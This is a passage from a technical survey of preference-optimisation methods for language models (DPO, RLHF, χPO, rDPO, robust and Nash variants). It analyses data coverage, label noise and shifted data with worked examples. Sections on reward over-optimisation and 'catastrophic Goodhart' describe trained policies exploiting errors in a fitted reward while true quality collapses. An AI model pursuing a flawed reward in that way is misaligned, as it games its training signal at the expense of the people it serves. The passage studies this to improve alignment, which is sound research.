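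Their main measurement therefore shows how often the RLHF-optimal policy itself would favour the response labelled as worse. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, they find that 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset violate the condition, and they instead conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives on nearly half the data. Much of the 45.5% may reflect response length. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities. The reference policy's log-odds had a standard deviation of 47 across pairs, while the reward term averaged only 0.20.

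Neither DPO nor RLHF guarantees that the preferred response ends up more probable than the other one, as Yang and colleagues point out. A developer who wants that guarantee needs a different objective, such as their constrained preference optimisation (CPO). CPO adds a reward for favouring the preferred response, and the resulting loss requires a larger margin between the two responses. As published, the margin is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the two responses' probabilities under the reference policy. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, its reciprocal alone is about 10³⁰, so the experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities.

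In those experiments, CPO won 32.6% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, against 28.9% for DPO. Yang and colleagues then deliberately worsened the reference policy by training it on rejected responses. With this reference policy, DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of user requests, was 15–17%, and CPO's was 24–28%. This is good evidence that CPO helps when the reference policy is poor. It does so by relaxing the RLHF objective's pull towards the reference, so the improvement does not show that DPO had failed to find the RLHF policy.

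## Training data that miss the responses the trained model gives

Training can produce a bad policy if the dataset rarely compares the responses that the policy ends up giving, even when the network has ample capacity and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The dataset's coverage of those responses determines how much larger the reward error can be on them than on the data.

### How reward errors carry over to the policy

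Let μ(y | x) be the share of response y among the dataset's responses to prompt x. For a policy π, the ratio

w(y | x) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

is 500 if the policy gives a response 500 times as often as the data contain it. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by the largest ratio over all prompts and responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the average ratio over the policy's own responses,

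C(π) = E_π[w] = E_μ[w²].

The two expressions are equal because averaging over the policy's responses is the same as averaging over the data with weight w. C(π) is 1 when the policy matches the data and never exceeds the largest ratio.

Reweighting the data also shows how errors carry over. Let e(x, y) be the error in the fitted reward, after removing the constant for each prompt that comparisons can't determine. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

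E_π|e| = E_μ[w · |e|] ≤ √E_μ[w²] · √E_μ[e²] = √C(π) · ε,

where ε is the root mean squared error on the data. Here ε is the violation size and √C(π) is the amplification factor. No smaller factor would work for every possible error, because the two sides are equal when the error is proportional to w.

Suppose one response has a probability of 0.001 in the data and a fitted reward that is 3 too high, while all other rewards are exact. Then ε is √(0.001 · 9), or 0.095. A policy that gives this response with probability 0.5 has an expected error of 1.5, about 16 times ε. The bound is almost exact here, since C(π) is 0.5²/0.001 + 0.5²/0.999, or about 250, and its square root is 15.8. Yet the KL divergence between the policy and the data is only 2.8 nats.

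If the response is rarer in the data but the policy still gives it half the time, the expected error remains 1.5 and the other quantities change as follows:

| Probability of the response in the data | Error on the data, ε | Amplification factor, √C(π) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 16 | 2.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 | 500 | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000003 | 500,000 | 13.1 |

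The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, while the error bound depends on the average of the ratio itself. The amplification factor therefore grows much faster than the divergence.

### What a KL penalty limits

RLHF can arrive at such a policy by itself. Suppose the common responses all have a true reward of 2, and the response with probability 0.001 has a true reward of 0 but a fitted reward of 3. If the data come from the reference policy, the closed-form solution gives:

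| β | Probability of the rare response | Average fitted reward | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| 0.145 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 2.96 | 0.09 | 6.4 |

As the penalty weakens, the fitted reward rises and the true reward collapses, although the error on the data stays at 0.095. This is reward over-optimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied in language models in 2023. They found that true performance starts to fall if training lets the KL divergence grow too large, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024).

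A KL penalty does limit how much probability can move to rare responses. If a group of responses has total probability p under the reference policy, a policy at KL divergence d can give that group a probability of at most

(d + log 2) / log(1/p).

At d = 2.76 and p = 0.001 the limit is 0.5, which the policy in the first example reaches. At p = 10⁻⁶ it is 0.25, so making the response a thousand times rarer only halves the limit. The limit is still useful if the reward errors are known to be bounded. For example, if no reward is wrong by more than 3, a response with probability 0.25 adds at most 0.75 to the expected error.

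A KL penalty works much better when large errors are extremely rare. If the errors under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average error under any other policy is at most s · √(2 · KL). With s = 0.095 and a divergence of 2.76, this bound is 0.22. The average error in the example reaches 1.5 because a single response is wrong by 32 standard deviations, which would essentially never happen with a normal distribution.

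All of this assumes that the comparisons are between responses from the reference policy. When a developer reuses comparisons between another model's responses, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy rather than to the model that wrote those responses. The policy can then have zero KL divergence from its reference and still give responses that the data barely cover.

### Covering the target or covering every policy

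The regret of a trained policy π̂ relative to a target policy π* is the sum of three terms:

- the amount by which the fitted reward underestimates π*
- the fitted reward of π* minus that of π̂
- the amount by which the fitted reward overestimates π̂

If training maximises the fitted reward, the second term can't be positive. Applying the error bound to the other two gives

regret ≤ (√C(π*) + √C(π̂)) · ε.

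In the example, a target that gives only common responses has a C very close to 1. But the policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives the rare response, so its C is 1,000. The bound is 3.1 and the actual regret is 2.

A guarantee of this kind has to allow for the largest C(π) among all the policies that training could return, because nobody knows beforehand which one it will be. This requirement is called all-policy coverage. Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover the target. A guarantee based on single-policy coverage is much more useful, because it ensures that the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. These include the reference policy, which covers itself perfectly, so the trained policy also isn't much worse than the reference.

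Zhu and colleagues describe a problem with four responses in which regret stays high even though the data cover the best response. Their remedy is to lower uncertain rewards. This is an instance of pessimism, the principle of judging each option by the worst value that is plausible given the data.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF

Song and colleagues compare the coverage that DPO and RLHF need when the comparisons come from the reference policy and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. For DPO, they bound the regret by a multiple of C_glo · ε, where C_glo is the largest ratio of any policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. For RLHF, they replace C_glo with the largest such ratio among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

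The RLHF policy's divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β if every fitted reward lies between −R′ and R′. The RLHF policy scores at least as well as the reference on average fitted reward minus the penalty, which is β times the divergence. Its average fitted reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R′, so the penalty is at most 2R′.

The DPO loss imposes no such limit. The policy affects it only through the ratio of the two compared responses' probabilities, so the loss stays the same if training halves both and moves the remaining probability to a response that nobody compared. Song and colleagues use this in a counterexample with three responses, where the reference policy produces only the first two. Suppose it produces each with probability 0.5, their true rewards are equal, and β is 0.1. A policy with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 has implicit rewards that are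 only 0.01 too low on the first two responses. But the reference never produces the third response, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite and its KL-regularised objective is minus infinity.

Gopalan and colleagues question whether DPO would return such a policy. The loss doesn't exclude it, because the policy has the right reward gap on the only pair in the data. The policy that training returns therefore depends on the network and the optimiser. Song and colleagues provide some evidence that the problem can occur. They simulated 500 responses with unrelated rewards and used DPO to train a policy on 10,000 comparisons among half of them, and the average probability of the other half rose. Gopalan and colleagues also show, with their three-response example, that good coverage isn't sufficient.

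The two coverage conditions differ less sharply for language models, which give every response some probability, so both constants are finite but enormous. With responses of 53 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible responses, so at least one has a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁹ or less and C_glo is at least 10²⁴⁹. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the allowed divergence is 20 nats. A policy within that distance can still give the rarest response about 3% of the time, so the constant for RLHF is nearly as large.

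The closed-form solution gives a better limit for RLHF. The optimal policy's ratio is at most e^(2R′/β), or about 5 × 10⁸ with the same numbers, no matter how rare the response is. DPO would have the same limit if its implicit rewards stayed within the same range on all responses. RLHF's theoretical advantage comes from the bounded reward, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can fail in the same way without it. They justify the assumption on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output. DPO has no separate reward to clip, and its loss never involves responses outside the dataset.

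Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a KL penalty computed on responses that the policy generates during training. These responses need no labels. On a task of summarising posts from the website Reddit, HyPO improved both the win rate judged by GPT-4 and the KL divergence from the reference policy:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
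| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rate was still lower than those published for RLHF. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better, a possible benefit that their coverage analysis doesn't account for.

### When the model can generalise to unseen responses

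Ratios of probabilities don't account for relationships between responses. If the reward depends on features that responses share, comparisons between some responses also provide information about others, so the amplification factor can be far smaller.

Suppose three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reward gives the features weights of 1 and 10. The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10. If the dataset compares only the first two responses, the ratio for any policy that gives the third is infinite. But a linear reward that fits the gap of 4.5 between the first two must put the third another 4.5 higher. An error of 0.1 in the first gap becomes an error of 0.2 between the first and third responses, so the amplification factor is only 2. (The example is adapted from Song and colleagues, whose published version has the weights the other way round, which would make the unseen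 response the worst of the three.)

They confirmed this kind of generalisation in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. The comparisons involved only 50 of the responses, and the best response was not among them. Both DPO and RLHF made the best response more probable and the preferred responses in the data less probable. A fall in the probability of preferred responses, which developers often see with DPO, is therefore not always a sign of failure.

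This way of overcoming poor coverage depends on realisability, which here means that the reward is linear in the features. If it isn't, the third response could have a low reward without the data showing it. For a language model, the features are whatever the network has learned, and they can change during training.

### A penalty that matches the error bound

Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence to obtain a guarantee that requires coverage only of the target policy. They define the divergence as half the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy. This equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so the penalty increases with C(π), which controls error transfer.

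In the proof, a trained policy may benefit from an overestimate of up to √C(π) · ε, but the χ² penalty subtracts about β · C(π)/2, so the net benefit is never more than ε²/(2β), however large C(π) is. A KL penalty can't guarantee this because the KL divergence may grow only like the logarithm of C(π). For the policy that gives the rare response half the time, the overestimate is 1.5. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.28 and the χ² penalty is 12.5.

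Huang and colleagues' method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO by replacing log w in the implicit reward with w + log w, where w is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which they keep alongside the new χ² penalty. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy could give some responses zero probability, and the formula that expresses the reward through the policy would fail for those responses.

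The extra term tightens the limit on how far the optimal policy can raise any response's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability is at most 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under a KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of χPO relative to a target π* is at most a constant times

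V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V is the largest gap between the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The theorem assumes that:

- labels follow the Bradley-Terry model
- both responses in each pair come from the reference policy
- the policy class contains the optimal policy for the combined penalties
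- V is finite, which developers can enforce by clipping
- β suits the target's coverage, which is unknown in practice

With a β chosen without that knowledge, √C(π*) becomes C(π*).

χPO therefore needs less coverage than DPO but still needs realisability and a single score, and the bound has no term for small violations of either. The bound is also too loose to use numerically. If R is 3, V is 6 and C(π*) is 2, then even ignoring the constant, a regret bound of 1 requires about 12 million comparisons times log(|Π|/δ). Most of this comes from the factor e^(2R), which reflects how little labels reveal about reward gaps when people almost always agree.

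Huang and colleagues illustrate the advantage of χPO with four responses. For n = 1,000, the reference policy gives a safe response with probability 0.5, two rare responses with probability 0.0005 each, and a worthless response the rest of the time. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the model class allows either assignment. There is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in 1,000 comparisons, in which case the data can't show which is the good one. If the fit picks the wrong one, the regret relative to always giving the safe response is:

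| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.012 |

DPO does best at β = 0.145. It beats χPO at that value, but χPO's best result is about ten times better than DPO's. With the best β, DPO's regret in this example still shrinks like 1/√n, so poor coverage alone doesn't make DPO fail. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β.

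They also compared the methods on the Reddit summarisation task with a model of about 1 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between the methods is within the margin of error. χPO degrades much less with weak regularisation and long training, although it too gets worse between two and four passes at β = 0.05. When β is small, comparing the methods at the same β also gives χPO an advantage, because χPO's penalty is stronger.

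Single-policy coverage is not enough when no single score explains the preferences. A common target then is the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner well, with no coverage ratio above 2, but for any algorithm and any amount of data, the expected shortfall is at least 1/8 in one of them. When a score exists, comparing a response with a few common ones is enough to place it relative to all others, but without a score, the response may still lose to an opponent that the data never include. The result concerns general preferences, so it doesn't show that a small triangle-curl has the same effect.

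### Reward errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues write the fitted reward as the true reward plus an error, and study how a KL penalty performs when that error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly, as t grows, than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0.

If the fitted reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy provably achieves an arbitrarily high average fitted reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. One can construct such a policy by raising the total probability of responses with a fitted reward above t to c/t, for a fixed c. This adds at least about c to the average, while the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

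Suppose the fitted reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ under the reference policy. Responses with a fitted reward above 10,000 then have a total probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this probability to 0.001 increases the average fitted reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.02. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average, so the policy scores much higher than the reference on the fitted reward but about the same on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A χ² penalty would rule out this policy because its C(π) is about a million.

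Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The closed-form solution shows why, at least when the tails are thin enough for an optimum to exist at every β. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β). If the two factors are independent, the distribution of the true reward changes exactly as it would without any error.

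This argument requires the error to be independent of the true reward. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. Selecting responses with an extremely high fitted reward then picks mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true reward as 0, but it is 1, because responses with a true reward near 1 can reach the same fitted reward with slightly smaller errors, which are more likely. Their point stands, since the average true reward stays bounded however hard one optimises.

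They also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit at low KL divergence. Giving the best text it found 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average fitted reward by only 0.02.

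These results are moderate evidence against heavy tails. A sample of 16,000 gives little information about events rarer than about one in 16,000, but optimisation can reach far rarer ones. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Finally, the measurements are of the fitted reward, not its error, although Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual.

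If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence between the error and the true reward, for example when the features that earn undeserved reward also make a response worse. They allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's study might have differed from the open ones.

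### Estimating coverage in a trained model

Developers can compute the probability of any response under both the trained policy and the reference, so the KL divergence is easy to estimate from the policy's own responses. C(π) is much harder, because a few responses with enormous ratios can dominate the average. But the divergence gives a lower limit. The average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, so if the data come from the reference policy,

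C(π) ≥ e^KL.

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues trained with DPO, the divergence of 44.9 implies that C(π) is at least 3 × 10¹⁹, so the amplification factor is at least 5.6 billion. HyPO's divergence of 27.1 lowers this minimum to about 750,000. Multiplying any realistic reward error by either number gives a bound too large to be useful. The bound allows for the worst possible pattern of errors, so the trained models' rewards weren't necessarily badly wrong. But if RLHF and DPO work on such models, coverage measured by probability ratios can't explain why. Generalisation across similar responses is a more plausible explanation.

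Another approach measures coverage through the comparisons themselves. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) treats the responses to a prompt as points in a network and the number of comparisons between two responses as the strength of their connection. The uncertainty about the difference between two responses' rewards then behaves like electrical resistance. If the data contain 100 comparisons of A with B and four of B with C, the resistance between A and C is 1/100 + 1/4, or 0.26, nearly all of it from the connection between B and C. The method lowers each response's reward in proportion to its uncertainty. In a simulated grid world with uneven comparisons, this raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609.

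The theory requires comparisons to connect all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses. Preference datasets for language models often contain only one pair per prompt, which leaves every other response unconnected. In their language-model experiment, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the comparison counts with a score based on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 58%. Because the score doesn't use the counts, the experiment doesn't test whether counts can measure coverage in a language model.

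## Methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, shifted data or a wrong preference model

Some training methods use a loss designed to work even when a particular assumption fails. AuxDPO is designed for a policy class that is too limited, and χPO for poor coverage. Other methods target wrong labels, shifted data or preferences that no single score explains. Each method replaces the assumption it relaxes with a new one, such as a known error rate or a limit on how far the data can shift, and its guarantee depends on that assumption.

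### Correcting for wrong labels

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that random errors then reverse each label independently with the same probability p, which is below 1/2. Let m be the implicit reward of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser, and let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the DPO loss. Reversing a label turns m into −m. A corrected loss c should equal the clean loss once we average over the random reversals:

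(1 − p) · c(m) + p · c(−m) = ℓ(m).

The equation must also hold with m and −m swapped. Multiplying the first version by 1 − p, the second by p, and subtracting gives

c(m) = ((1 − p) · ℓ(m) − p · ℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2p).

Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, this equals ℓ(m) − m · p/(1 − 2p). The resulting method, robust DPO (rDPO), is therefore DPO with a bonus for larger gaps. An earlier heuristic, Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO), adds a penalty of p · m instead. Wrong labels shrink the fitted gaps. rDPO undoes this shrinkage, whereas cDPO shrinks the gaps further so that the policy doesn't overfit individual wrong labels.

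Random clicks on 2% of comparisons reverse 1% of labels, which makes ordinary fitting estimate a reward gap of 6.9 as 4.5. The corrected loss with p = 0.01 recovers the true gap.

For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d fixed features, apart from the normalising constant, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times

√κ / (γ · β · (1 − 2p)) · √(d/n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, κ is smaller when the reference policy's responses cover the features well, and γ is small when implicit reward gaps can be large. rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean labels to get the same bound, where p is the share of labels that are wrong. This is 1.6 times as many when p is 10% and 25 times as many when p is 40%. The bound shrinks to zero with more data, but only because the theorem assumes that the developer knows p.

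### When the assumed error rate is wrong

In practice the developer has to guess the rate. Call the guess q, and take a pair for which the clean label always favours the same response. If m is now the gap in the correct direction, the expected corrected loss is

((1 − p − q)/(1 − 2q)) · ℓ(m) + ((p − q)/(1 − 2q)) · ℓ(−m).

| True rate p | Assumed rate q | Weight on the correct order | Weight on the reversed order | Gap with the lowest loss |
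|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | Infinite; the loss approaches zero |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.167 | −0.167 | Infinite; the loss has no lower bound |

A guess that is too low still corrects part of the error, but the weight on ℓ(−m) becomes negative when the guess is too high. As the gap m grows, ℓ(m) goes to zero and ℓ(−m) grows like m, so the expected loss keeps falling. In the last row, it is about −10 when m is 60.

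The problem is less common under the Bradley-Terry model because some clean labels favour the worse response. The expected loss on a pair has a minimum as long as each response receives less than 1 − q of the recorded labels. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the limit is 80%, which corresponds to a clean preference probability of 7/8, or a reward gap of 1.95.

When people nearly always agree, even a small error in the guessed rate of wrong labels can greatly change the fitted gap. For a true gap of 6.9 and a true rate of 1%, a guess of 0.5% gives a fitted gap of 5.1, and a guess of 1.2% gives no finite gap. When the true gap is 1 and the true rate is still 1%, even a guess of 10% only raises the fitted gap to 1.28.

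The problem is worse when each pair has only one label, as is common in preference datasets. If the network can fit such a pair independently of the others, rDPO's loss on the recorded label has no lower bound for any positive q, even the correct one. As the gap widens, DPO's gradient weight on the pair shrinks to zero, but rDPO's never falls below q/(1 − 2q), which is 0.125 for q = 0.1 and 2 for q = 0.4.

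Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in theory by assuming the scores are bounded. In real training, the main safeguards are shared parameters and short runs. Because a network uses the same parameters for every pair, it can't easily widen the gap on all of them when similar pairs have opposite labels. Their sentiment experiment was also short, with 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes over the data. Developers can also choose a low guess for q, because any value between zero and p reduces the error without making the expected loss unbounded.

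Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning q by cross-validation, and chose q = 0.1 for a dialogue dataset by comparing accuracy on held-out pairs. This can find a value that trains well, but it doesn't estimate the error rate, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap.

Another option is to model the errors directly and minimise −log((1 − q) · σ(m) + q · σ(−m)). If q is correct, this is maximum likelihood with a correct model, so it recovers the true gap given enough labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that the average of this loss differs from the clean loss, but the two don't need to match for the fit to be right. The loss also never falls below −log(1 − q). But it isn't convex in m, so it is harder to prove that training finds the minimum.

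Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using data in which 40% of the labels had been reversed. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO, while DPO trained on clean labels reached 0.99. The experiment suits rDPO because the researchers knew the error rate exactly. In addition, the clean labels always marked the response with the higher reward as preferred, so continuing to widen the gaps did no harm.

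Anthropic's dialogue data are a harder test because nobody knows their error rate. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

Real errors are also unlikely to occur at a single rate. *RE-PO*, a paper on noisy preference labels, attributes these errors to mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and low-effort or adversarial answers. If the rate varies between annotators or prompts, a single value of q will be too high for some pairs and too low for others.

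### Guarding against shifted data

A model's users may ask different questions from those in the training data, or prefer different answers. Distributionally robust training prepares for this by minimising the loss on the worst distribution within some distance of the training distribution P₀:

minimise over policies the maximum, over all P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ, of the average DPO loss under P.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the distance D by KL divergence or by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move between examples. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, for DPO and for both stages of RLHF.

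With total variation, the algorithm moves a share ρ of each batch's total weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest loss, then takes a training step with the new weights.

If the users' data lie within the radius ρ, the average loss on those data can't exceed the worst-case loss, by the definition of a maximum. The theorems concern how well an algorithm can minimize the worst-case loss. For linear rewards, Mandal and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² training steps, each with a batch of about 1/ε² pairs, bring this loss within a multiple of ε of its minimum, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the minimum is small.

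For log-linear policies, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that the error in the policy's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas halving Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound takes four times as many. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues measure the error from the solution of the worst-case problem, which generally differs from the RLHF-optimal policy. Both groups still assume that the training labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

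The radius ρ is an assumption about people the developer hasn't sampled. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues motivate their method with a training population that mostly favours one response and users who mostly favour the other. Suppose A gets 74% of the training labels but only 26% of the users' choices. To cover these users, ρ must be at least 0.48, the total variation distance between the two distributions. But any radius of 0.24 or more includes an even split between A and B, and the fit with the lowest worst-case loss then has a reward gap of zero, which gives no preference between them. With ρ = 0.1, the fitted gap is 0.58, compared with 1.05 for ordinary DPO, but the guarantee doesn't cover these users.

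The developer can't find the right radius from the training data alone. They could find it using labels from the new users, but they could also train on those labels instead.

The distance measure limits which data shifts a method can cover. KL divergence and Mandal and colleagues' version of total variation only reweight examples that the training distribution can produce, so they can't represent a topic that never occurs in it. Wasserstein distance can represent one, but it requires choosing how to measure the distance between two pieces of text.

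Guarding against shifts can also worsen the effect of label noise, because wrongly labelled pairs tend to have high losses. Suppose people always prefer the better response in each pair, but errors reverse 10% of the labels. If ordinary DPO fits a common gap to all pairs, that gap is log 9, or 2.20. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case distribution doubles the share of wrong labels to 20%, and the fitted gap falls to 1.39.

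Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, use the same framework to handle noise. They distinguish low-quality data points from wrong preference labels, and argue that DPO is already somewhat robust to low-quality data points, to a degree that depends on β. *DPO-PRO*, which proposes another variant, criticises earlier distributionally robust methods as often too conservative and computationally demanding. It considers the worst case only over uncertainty in the preferences.

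Mandal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter base model on 400,000 comparisons with their method and evaluated it on two other datasets. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, with the clearest gains on reasoning tasks. This is direct evidence that the reweighting can help on new data, although it doesn't show that those data lay within the chosen radius.

### Targets that do not need a single score

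If no score explains people's preferences, there is no true reward for a policy to maximise. Methods that drop the Bradley-Terry model therefore need a different definition of an optimal policy.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), introduced by Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with (m − 1/2)². If a share s of the labels on a pair favours the first response, this loss is lowest when the gap is s − 1/2, so the gap is only 1/2 even when all labels agree.

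*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes IPO's target as the policy's total preference, the probability that people prefer its response to one from the reference policy. Under a squared loss, the best score for a response is an average over its opponents. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, this score is the response's average win probability against the reference, minus 1/2. By the closed-form solution, the policy whose implicit rewards equal these scores maximises total preference minus β times the KL divergence.

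With unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive policy class, IPO therefore finds this policy whether or not a Bradley-Terry score exists. However, the compared responses must come from the reference policy. If another model wrote them, the fitted scores are average win probabilities against that model instead.

Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and colleagues, treats training as a game in which two policies each try to give the preferred response. The target is a Nash equilibrium of this game, or minimax winner, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic. In a symmetric cycle of three responses, it gives each response a third of the time.

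This guarantee is stable under small errors. If a preference model's probabilities are all within ε of the true ones, an equilibrium computed from the model wins at least 1/2 − ε of the time against any opponent, so the amplification factor is 1. The policy can still change abruptly. For example, if the probability that A beats B falls from 0.505 to 0.495, the equilibrium policy switches from always answering A to always answering B.

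The new assumption is that the preference model is accurate for every pair of responses that the policy or an opponent might produce. This is a demanding coverage requirement, and Huang and colleagues' counterexamples show that covering the target policy alone isn't enough.

Density-ratio methods aim to reproduce the distribution of preferred responses. Let p₊ and p₋ be the distributions of preferred and non-preferred responses to a prompt. Higuchi and Suzuki's direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO) and a later method from Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, both train the policy to match p₊. They assume that

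π_ref = α · p₊ + (1 − α) · p₋,

with the same α for every prompt. This holds with α = 1/2 if both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, because each pair contributes one winner and one loser. It can fail if other models wrote the responses, or if people like the reference policy's responses to some prompts more often than to others.

DDRO estimates the ratio p₋/p₊, which can be infinite and causes spikes in the gradient. Its practical version changes the loss to prevent these spikes, so the original convergence proof no longer applies. Takahashi and colleagues' relative density ratio optimisation (RDRO) instead estimates p₊/π_ref, which is at most 1/α, so it doesn't need this change.

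If the mixture assumption holds and the policy class contains p₊, the RDRO policy converges to p₊ whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. But matching p₊ is a modest goal. When α is 1/2, sampling from p₊ is equivalent to drawing two responses from the reference policy and keeping the one an annotator prefers. If annotators always follow the same ranking, without ties, p₊ beats the reference policy only two thirds of the time, however much data the developer collects.

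The finite-sample bound also gives little information about language models, because it limits the average of (π̂ − p₊)², the squared difference in the probability of whole responses. If two policies are each uniform over a million responses and share none of them, this average is only 10⁻¹².

A small example shows how much the targets can differ. As in an earlier case, A beats B and C with probability 0.55 each, and B beats C with probability 0.9. Both responses in each pair come from a reference policy that gives A, B and C equally often, and β is 0.1 for the methods that use it. With unlimited data, the policies are:

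| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO with a Bradley-Terry fit | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| IPO | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| Nash learning without a KL penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DDRO or RDRO | 36% | 41% | 23% |

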